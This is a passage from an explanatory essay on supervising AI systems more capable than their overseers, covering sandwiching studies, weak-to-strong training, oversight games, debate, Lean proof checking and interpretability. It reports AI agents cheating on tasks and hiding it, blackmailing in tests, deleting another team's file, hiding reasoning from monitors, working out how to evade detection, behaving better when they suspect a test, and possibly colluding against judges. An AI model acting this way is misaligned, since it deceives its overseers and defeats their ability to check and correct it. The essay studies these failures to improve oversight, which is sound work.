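In a 2022 sandwiching experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found a less encouraging explanation, that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the others. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they went beyond one exchange with the chatbot, which is odd if they were succeeding by cross-examining it.

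Suppose a chatbot answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. A person knows the answers to 20 of the questions, including five that the chatbot gets wrong. By answering those 20 and copying the chatbot on the other 80, the person gets 80 right without ever judging whether the chatbot's answers are correct. If a newer chatbot knows everything the person knows, this method scores no higher than the chatbot alone, so an overseer who improves the results today could add nothing after the next upgrade.

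Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on people who knew the AI was usually right. In the first, 192 people discussed hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that was correct 75 per cent of the time, and some of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments helped when the AI was wrong but did not help overall. In the second, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

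Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, could explain this. A person who expects the AI to be right will find evidence for its answer more convincing. That expectation becomes more reasonable as the AI improves, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong experiments test whether a model can surpass a weaker model that supplies its training labels, some of which are wrong. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known result, from 2023. A model about as capable as GPT-4 learned from the labels of a model about as capable as GPT-2, and it recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them instead of just copying the weaker model's mistakes.

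Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent if it learned from correct labels. The gap is 20 percentage points, so a student that reaches 65 per cent with the teacher's labels has recovered a quarter of it and scores 0.25. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

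AI systems are now much better than people at finding ways to raise this score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a contest in which two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, for about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though they had not designed it for either.

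The first result came from two small models. Anthropic then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its usual training system and found no statistically significant improvement. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with.

The agents also cheated. One ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. The researchers disqualified such entries. More important for superhuman AI, the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that scored them against the correct answers, which nobody would have for a problem that no human can solve.

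Other experiments suggest that a weak teacher helps less as the gap between teacher and student widens. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, improved more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. Training on too many of the teacher's labels can also eventually erase the student's advantage. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes a more dangerous failure, in which the student becomes confidently wrong about cases in the teacher's blind spots. The teacher can't correct these errors, and because the student is confident, an overseer has no reason to look for them.

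### Measuring the effect of the gap

Most of these experiments compare only a few sizes of capability gap between the judge and the AI. But in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested up to 14 models in four games, with each model playing against all the others as both overseer and overseen.

They rated the models on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating in a game is lower than its opponent's by some gap, its chance of winning is

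1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

The overseer has a 50 per cent chance in an even match. Its chance falls to 24 per cent with a gap of 200 points, 9 per cent with 400 points and 1 per cent with 800 points.

Each model has a general rating, which serves as a proxy for overall ability and comes from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Each model also has two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as overseen. The experiments examine how much these two game ratings change as the general rating rises.

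Engels and colleagues expected a model's rating in a game to follow a curve with two plateaus as its general rating increases. Below a certain general rating, the model can't play the game at all, so a little more ability doesn't help. Above that point, its rating in the game rises in a straight line. Eventually it plays as well as anyone can, and more ability makes no difference, just as it wouldn't for a perfect player of noughts and crosses. The researchers tested this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the results roughly followed the curve.

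The steeper the line, the more a wider gap hurts the overseer. The table shows the overseer's chance of winning a game if the two sides start evenly matched and only the overseen AI improves. It gives this chance under four assumptions about how much the AI's skill at the game rises for each point it gains in general ability.

| Gap in general ability | Gains 1 point | Gains half a point | Gains 1 point, up to a plateau at 200 | Gains nothing |
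|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 24% | 36% | 24% | 50% |
| 400 | 9% | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| 800 | 1% | 9% | 24% | 50% |

A more capable AI is therefore not always harder to supervise. The overseer's chances stop falling once the AI reaches the limit of how well the task can be done, or when extra ability no longer helps it get past the overseer. This varied a good deal across the four games.

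| Game | What the overseer must do | Effect of ability on the overseer | Effect of ability on the overseen AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Improves | Almost none |
| Mafia, a party game | Find the secret enemy in a group | Improves strongly | Improves less |
| Code review | Notice a deliberate flaw in a program | Improves slightly | Improves strongly |
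| Role-played escape | Stop an AI from breaking out of a fictional company | Improves | Almost none |

In debate, better judges won more often, but better debaters did not. Engels and colleagues had expected this because the debaters argue against each other. The pattern was similar in two other sets of questions, but in a fourth set, the ability of the judges and debaters made little difference.

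Code review was the most worrying game because greater capability helped the overseen AI much more than it helped the overseer. More capable models were better at creating flaws that worked but no better at hiding those flaws, which makes the result less worrying. This could change if future models also get better at hiding flaws.

Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of supervision in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from added ability than the AI does. The choice of task therefore matters as much as the difference in ability between the overseer and the AI.

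### Chains of overseers

A chain of overseers might let people supervise an AI much more capable than they are. People would check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, and once they trusted it, it would check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, because an AI that deceived its overseer would then oversee the next one. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, four steps will all succeed only 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

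Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. The table applies the model from Engels and colleagues to an 800-point gap in general ability between the overseer and the AI. It assumes that both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. In the middle columns the overseer has a natural advantage of 400 points, so it would beat an AI of equal general ability 91 per cent of the time. In the last column it has no advantage.

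| Steps | Gap at each step | With advantage: each step succeeds | With advantage: whole chain succeeds | Without advantage: whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain of supervision helps only if checking is easier than cheating when both sides are equally capable. In that case, four steps are much better than one, but eight are too many. If checking isn't easier, a chain only makes supervision worse.

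Using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated how often supervision would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability. They estimated success rates of 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for code review and 9.4 per cent for the role-played escape, with lower rates for stronger systems. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

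These figures are calculations, since nobody ran a chain. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of at most 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. The calculations also assume that the steps fail independently. If one weakness caused every failure, a chain of four steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time could itself succeed 90 per cent of the time. If an AI colluded with the one it was checking, the chain could be worthless.

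Engels and colleagues add that the risk returns with each new attempt. If every new generation of AI brought a 10 per cent chance of losing control for good, the chance of avoiding that would fall below half by the seventh generation.

### How far the gradual decline can be trusted

The measurements support a gradual decline, with the overseer's odds of winning divided by ten for each extra 400 points the AI has in the game. But the decline looks smooth partly because the Elo formula turns any set of ratings into a smooth curve. A steep enough decline would also look abrupt. If an AI gained four points in a game for every point of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning would drop from 50 to 9 per cent over a gap of only 100 points in general ability.

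The games also did not test how an AI's conduct changes when it knows the overseer is unlikely to notice, which is one of the main reasons supervision can fail abruptly. The researchers told the overseen models to misbehave and measured how often the overseer caught them. Unlike the calculating surgeon in the first section, the models could not decide whether cheating was worth the risk.

The experiments also did not include collusion. Engels and colleagues assumed that both debaters would try to win, but they acknowledged that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The judge would then hear two arguments but be less protected than with one honest adviser.

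The games were short, and the models are now old. The experiments ran from February to April 2025, and the most capable model was a version of GPT-4o. The role-played escape lasted five rounds, and a model that can describe a clever plan might be unable to carry it out. Some simplifications made the overseer's task too easy. Real attacks on software, for instance, can be spread over many files, which makes them harder to spot. Other simplifications may have made the task too hard, since the overseers in the code game were AIs and a person would have spotted many of the flaws they had to find.

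### Using each AI to make the next one safe

AI companies are planning something close to a chain. Cotra, who devised the analogy of the eight-year-old heir, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in safety work. She is fairly optimistic about using early systems to control and align the next generation, which would then do the same for the one after. She points out that people have often used a technology against the problems it created, as when the police use cars to catch criminals who have cars.

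Her optimism depends on having enough time. In his introduction to the interview, published in 2026, Rob Wiblin reports her view that uncontrollable superintelligence could arrive perhaps a year or less after AI research is automated. If four generations of AI appeared in that year, each would have about three months to check its successor. The companies would also have to move a lot of AI labour from making models more capable to making them safe, while competing with rivals who might not, and none has committed to moving a particular share.

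In an early trial, AI did part of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid ten faults, such as deception and flattery. With only about 2,400 training examples, the model scored nearly as well as the version that Anthropic released. But people had already identified those faults and knew how to measure them, while an overseer in a chain would also have to find faults that nobody had yet described.

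Cotra argues that if people rely on AI for this and check everything it does, they slow the work down, possibly by too much to keep up, but if they stop checking, they give the AI systems the power to take over. She considers it crucial to work out when people can safely rely on what the systems produce. The experiments so far can show this only for tasks where someone already knows the right answer.

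## Is there any check that works however large the gap?

Some checks work however large the gap, but only for questions whose right answer someone can define exactly. A computer can check a mathematical proof in the same way whether a student or a superhuman AI wrote it, and theorists have designed tests that even a prover of unlimited ability could almost never cheat. Unlike most experiments with weak judges, these checks don't need an answer key. But they don't cover most expert advice, because nobody can write down precisely what would make it right.

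### Hard to find, easy to check

Suppose a client needs two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Someone who tried the prime numbers in order would fail 22 times before reaching one that works. If an expert says the answer is 83 and 97, the client can check it with one multiplication. For a 600-digit number, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find the two factors in a lifetime, but a laptop can still multiply them in an instant to check the answer.

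The client doesn't need to know how the expert found the numbers, whether the expert is honest, or who trained the expert. The check also stays just as easy however much better the expert gets at searching.

A puzzle about internet security turned out to be of this kind. The National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for a widely used cryptographic standard adopted in 2000. It never explained where they came from, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. The usual story was that an employee had made them from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives the real answer, which an AI model found in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock.

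Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes checking this by writing a separate version of the program. A match is very strong evidence, because a wrong explanation of this kind would have practically no chance of producing even one seed. Each seed has about 10^48 possible values, while there were only about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, when the agency made the seeds.

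Valsorda could not find out why the agency published only about half of the usable seeds the program produces.

### Asking random questions

Some true answers come with no evidence that a client could check directly. Suppose a wine merchant says two bottles contain different wines, but the client can't taste any difference. The client can toss a coin out of the merchant's sight, pour a glass from one bottle or the other depending on the result, and ask the merchant which bottle it came from.

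The merchant can always tell the wines apart if they differ, but even the best taster can only guess if they are the same. The chance that a false claim goes undetected halves with every round, from 50 per cent after one to 3 per cent after five, 0.1 per cent after ten and about one in a million after 20.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A verifier of limited ability asks random questions, and a prover who may have unlimited ability answers them. Skill at tasting doesn't help the merchant cheat, because no amount of it reveals a hidden coin toss.

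Random spot checks are much weaker than the wine test, where a false claim has an even chance of failing each question. The insurance clerk who checked 20 of 20,000 decisions was unlikely to find any particular bad one, because a mistake in one decision doesn't show in the others.

The same method works for some hard mathematical problems. It can be very difficult to tell whether two large networks are identical apart from the labels on their points, but a verifier can easily pick one at random, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which network it was. In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even those that would take far too long to solve.

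### What the theory proves about debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, showed that a judge can get similar power from two competing experts. Suppose two AI systems disagree over the sum of about a million numbers. The system that proposed the total must also give the sums of the first and second halves, and the judge checks that these add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They then divide that half in the same way.

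After 20 rounds, the two sides are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has done 20 additions instead of a million. If an opponent challenges a correct total, the judge will find that the disputed number is right.

The table shows which questions a fast but limited judge can settle with different kinds of help.

| Help | Questions the judge can settle | Name of the class |
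|---|---|---|
| None | Those the judge can solve quickly | P |
| One adviser who supplies evidence | Those whose answers the judge can check quickly, such as factoring | NP |
| Two debaters and many rounds | Those a computer could solve with limited memory, even if it would take far too long | PSPACE |

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge is a computer program that never makes a mistake. After the debates in the previous section, human judges were right only 58 to 70 per cent of the time.

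The honest debater may also be unable to play perfectly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that under the original rules, perfect play might take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They designed new rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent can use exponentially many. For a problem of size 100, for example, a polynomial number might be 100², or 10,000, while an exponential number might be 2^100, or about 10^30. In theory, an honest AI could therefore win a debate against a dishonest one with far more computing power.

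### A flaw that neither side can find

The opponent in the million-number debate could always find the wrong half by adding up the numbers, but some arguments contain a flaw that nobody can locate.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can tell that the number is not prime, because quick tests can show this without finding a factor. But to win, the opponent must point to a range that contains one, which is as hard as factoring the number. If it guesses, it will be right one time in 1,000.

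Cross-examining the dishonest debater may not help, because that debater may not know where the flaw is either. The judge also can't side with anyone who says there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest critic could say that about any sound argument. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but there might be no such test for a long argument about a new drug.

Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the rules so that the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be right and doesn't have to find the flaw. The first debater must then choose a step and argue that the estimate for it is too high or too low, but it has no good way to choose if it can't locate the flaw.

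In the prime-number example, the opponent could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. If the doubts were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be only 37 per cent, so the argument would not establish its conclusion.

However, honest arguments can fail in the same way. The guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions survive small errors in the estimates. It would not cover a sound argument with 1,000 necessary steps, each slightly doubtful. Long mathematical proofs depend on every step, so it is better to remove the doubt about each step than to estimate it.

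### Letting a computer check every step

Lean is a computer language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. This check requires no insight into why the proof works, and the kernel should reject a proof with a single wrong step among millions.

This has changed how people check AI-written proofs. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. For the ten later results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the AI also wrote a version of each proof in Lean, which a computer can check.

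In October, OpenAI announced three much bigger results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Another showed that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Computers checked both proofs in Lean. The written material on Yang–Mills ran to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, but nobody had to read it to find out whether the Lean proof was valid.

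### What people still have to read

People still have to check that the theorem the computer checks is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

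A slip that makes the statement false would do little harm, since Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof and readers may think it shows more than it does.

This nearly happened with Yang–Mills. OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five outside experts, who reported their findings in November. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the company's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relied on, which Lean can't detect.

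The committee's members only had to know what physicists and mathematicians mean by Yang–Mills theory, which is much easier than finding the proof. Outside experts far less able than an AI can therefore still do the part of the check that a computer can't, as long as they understand what the theorem is about.

The amount they have to read varies enormously. The table gives three examples from Xena. All three also rely on Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts have checked carefully.

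| Theorem | Size of the computer code | What people must read to check the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's last theorem | 13 million lines | About 2 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | More than 250,000 lines | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines | Possibly most of it |

The amount depends on how many unfamiliar concepts the statement uses, and has little to do with how hard the proof is. Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, but a schoolchild can understand the statement. The finite simple groups are harder to define, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. If an AI proved a theorem about concepts it had invented, people might have to spend years learning the definitions before they knew what it had proved. A proof checker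 doesn't close this gap in ideas, which the first section described.

The presence of Lean code can also mislead readers. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the main theorem. For example, one paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a weaker result. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but someone who heard only that a paper had been "checked in Lean" might assume that it did.

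### Bugs in the checker

A proof checker is software, and a clever enough prover might find its bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule for generating numbers. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), a second checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Developers had already fixed the second bug, and they fixed Lean's within an hour of receiving the report.

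Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that a second checker was worth having, and knew of no case where one had caught an error the main checker missed. De Moura, who created Lean, soon had some evidence to the contrary, as an AI specialised in security found several more mistakes in the kernel and the second checker caught all of them.

A mathematician who is only trying to prove a theorem will almost never stumble on a bug that makes a proof checker accept an invalid proof, but an AI that gains from having its proofs accepted might search for one. A perfect checker would work equally well however large the expertise gap, but a flawed one becomes less reliable as the prover gets better at finding flaws.

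*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four more checkers that Lean's developers have added in response. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that its method is consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof, so people don't have to take Claude's word for it. Another checker is a translation into a different programming language, so that a bug in one language's tools is unlikely to affect both.

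Size may become a bigger problem. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to process Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, and succeeded only after borrowing a 96-core machine. Some people now propose mathematical libraries of more than a billion lines, which the additional checkers can't currently handle.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most calculations in physics have no such checker. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, for an average of under $3 each. Graders initially marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions they were using contained errors.

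Mistakes in an answer key matter more as the AI gets better. Suppose the key is wrong on three questions out of 100. If a mediocre AI gets 40 questions wrong, including those three, the graders will correctly mark 40 answers wrong. If a superb AI gets only one wrong, they will mark four answers wrong, three of them only because the key is wrong, so an overseer who trusted the key would mostly be correcting the AI when it was right.

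The physicists could resolve this because each problem was short enough for a person to rework. They could not do the same for a calculation that would take a person's whole career. A correct final formula may also come from a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, also requires the solver to handle conventions properly and recognise when a formula applies, so the grader has to understand the derivation.

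### How far formal checks could spread

More of physics may become checkable. In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, translated the construction of a simple quantum field theory into Lean to show that long arguments in mathematical physics could be translated this way. By October, OpenAI had a Lean proof about the much harder Yang–Mills theory. But many physicists use approximations that nobody has justified rigorously, and Lean can't check a step that has no exact rule behind it.

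Software is another promising area, because a program is already a formal object, but it is hard to say exactly what a program should do. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts its customers by name, with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer would pass, since an empty list is in order. The company can fix this by also requiring that the list contain the same customers as before. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody could list all the conditions that make a hospital's record system good.

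A programmer who built a complete website in Lean similarly concluded that proof can guarantee only part of such a site (Leangineering, *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4*, 2026). Most of the work was ordinary engineering, which the programmer checked with ordinary tests.

AI might help by translating ordinary language into formal statements, but then someone has to check the translation. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing. They also show that the Lean proof OpenAI announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof.

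This objection is weaker than it sounds for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, because once people have confirmed that the formal statement is right, a valid Lean proof establishes it even if the written argument is different or wrong. The objection is more serious for someone who wants to use the written argument for something else. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that a Lean proof gives no understanding, and that the written version introduced the crucial idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious.

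Most expert advice is much further from a formal statement than any of this. The patient with the painful knee wants to know whether to have the operation. A formal version of the question would need to specify how much pain is worth how many weeks of recovery, and what would happen to the knee without surgery. The patient may not know how to weigh pain against recovery time, and no proof can establish what would happen to the knee, because that has to come from evidence.

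An AI could still list its assumptions and give a computer-checked proof that its advice follows from them. The patient and a doctor would then have to judge only the assumptions, which would largely close the gap in reasoning. But if one of 1,000 assumptions were false, they would be unable to tell which one, like the debater who knew that a number was not prime but could not find a factor.

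## What can an overseer do to an AI that no client can do to a doctor?

An AI's developers can give it the same case thousands of times, compare copies that differ in one respect, retrain it, and examine its internal activity. No patient can do any of this to a doctor, so the record of supervising human experts may make supervising AI look harder than it is. These methods also apply to advice that nobody could formally prove correct, and some work even if the overseer could never do the AI's job. They are much weaker against an AI that can tell when someone is testing it.

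### The same patient a thousand times

Johnson and Rehavi had to compare different mothers, who may have differed in more than knowledge. An overseer could avoid this problem by giving copies of an AI the same case and changing only one detail. Suppose 1,000 copies of a medical AI read a file with a note that the patient is a surgeon, and another 1,000 read the same file with a note that the patient is a florist. If 300 of the first group recommend an operation and 350 of the second, the difference must come from the note or from chance, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 60 tries. The overseer would have good evidence that the AI treats uninformed patients differently, even without knowing whether the patient needed the operation. The comparison would not reveal an error that all the copies share.

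Companies already test AI agents repeatedly to see how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one task in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

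| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A patient choosing between surgeons has nothing like this table. Small differences in it mean little, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is clear. GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the most capable models available, so greater ability does not seem to make cheating unavoidable. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

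Someone still has to recognise the cheating, and logs are more useful for this than asking the AI, which is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 records of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when told not to.

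Testers can also plant an opportunity to cheat and use a program to detect whether the AI takes it, as Efroni (2026) did in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. This resembles the laptop experiment, where the researchers knew what an honest repair involved because they had loosened the memory modules themselves. This method works even if the tester could not do the task, but it detects only the planted cheat.

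### Copies that differ in one respect

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents that tested whether cheating spreads between agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen nothing.

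An overseer can control what each copy of an AI sees, which a medical regulator can't do with doctors. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, so catching one copy may not be enough once others have seen what it did. Hiding rejected work from other agents would probably prevent much of the spread.

Developers can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself, whereas a patient has no copy of a surgeon from before the surgeon joined a hospital that paid for each operation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons, the small units that carry out a model's calculations, before and after training that had produced hidden behaviours. The comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours.

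### Choosing what the AI learns

The eight-year-old in Cotra's analogy could only choose among applicants, but developers can change an AI they don't like, test the new version and discard it if it is worse. The trial on an unfinished Claude model, described earlier, showed that retraining can reduce known faults.

Anthropic has also tried teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. This cut the rate at which Claude used blackmail in tests from 65 to 19 per cent, according to monkfrom.earth's *Anthropic Built a Way to Read Claude's Mind in Plain English*. That is a large improvement, but 19 per cent is still a higher rate than a hospital would accept from a surgeon, even if the blackmail happened only in difficult situations.

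### Examining internal activity

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that 72 per cent of cheating episodes included an explicit written rationale. But this evidence is getting less reliable. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

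Overseers can look at an AI's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate these numbers into ordinary language. Nobody has a correct translation to compare with, so Anthropic trains two modified copies of the model together. One describes the activations in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct them from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the score. This is like judging a description of a painting by asking someone who has never seen the painting to reproduce it.

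The translations have already been useful. After Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, they indicated that the model had been working out how to avoid detection. They also helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

Anthropic also tested the method on a model it had given a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and an AI auditor had to identify the motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the translations and less than 3 per cent without them.

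An overseer can repeat an audit, so even a 13 per cent success rate can be useful. If attempts were independent, ten of them would include the right answer about 75 per cent of the time, along with many wrong ones. The overseer could then test each suggested motive by using it to predict how the model would behave in a new situation, which may be much easier than finding the motive in the first place.

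However, the translations can be wrong. They sometimes include details that were never in the conversation, which people can check. They may also misdescribe the model's reasoning, which is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and seeks other evidence before fully trusting the translations.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how its models work internally, used to aim mainly to explain their mechanisms completely. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it now prioritises work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating the models' internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*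 (Smith et al., 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

### When the AI recognises the test

A surgeon who knows an examiner is watching may take extra care. Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI systems can also notice when someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

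The translated activations suggest that Claude often suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in 16 per cent of cases in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations. These figures do not show that Claude behaved better because it suspected a test. But the activations also showed signs of suspicion when Claude chose not to blackmail anyone in the simulated blackmail test, so good results there are hard to interpret.

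Suppose an AI cheats on 8 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test.

| Share of tests the AI recognises | Cheating measured in tests | Cheating in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 25% | 6% | 8% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% | 8% |

If a model cheats less often in tests, it may have become more honest or better at spotting tests. Running more tests would not show which, because the overseer would only measure more precisely the rate of cheating in tests, which may differ from the rate in real use.

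This is why some people distrust good results. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that OpenAI released Astra less than two months after a model that cheated, and may have trained both in similar ways. Neither argument shows that Astra behaves worse outside tests, and developers can make real improvements quickly. Tests built from real tasks might be harder to recognise, since Claude rarely showed suspicion in ordinary use.

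### Rewarding what the grader can see

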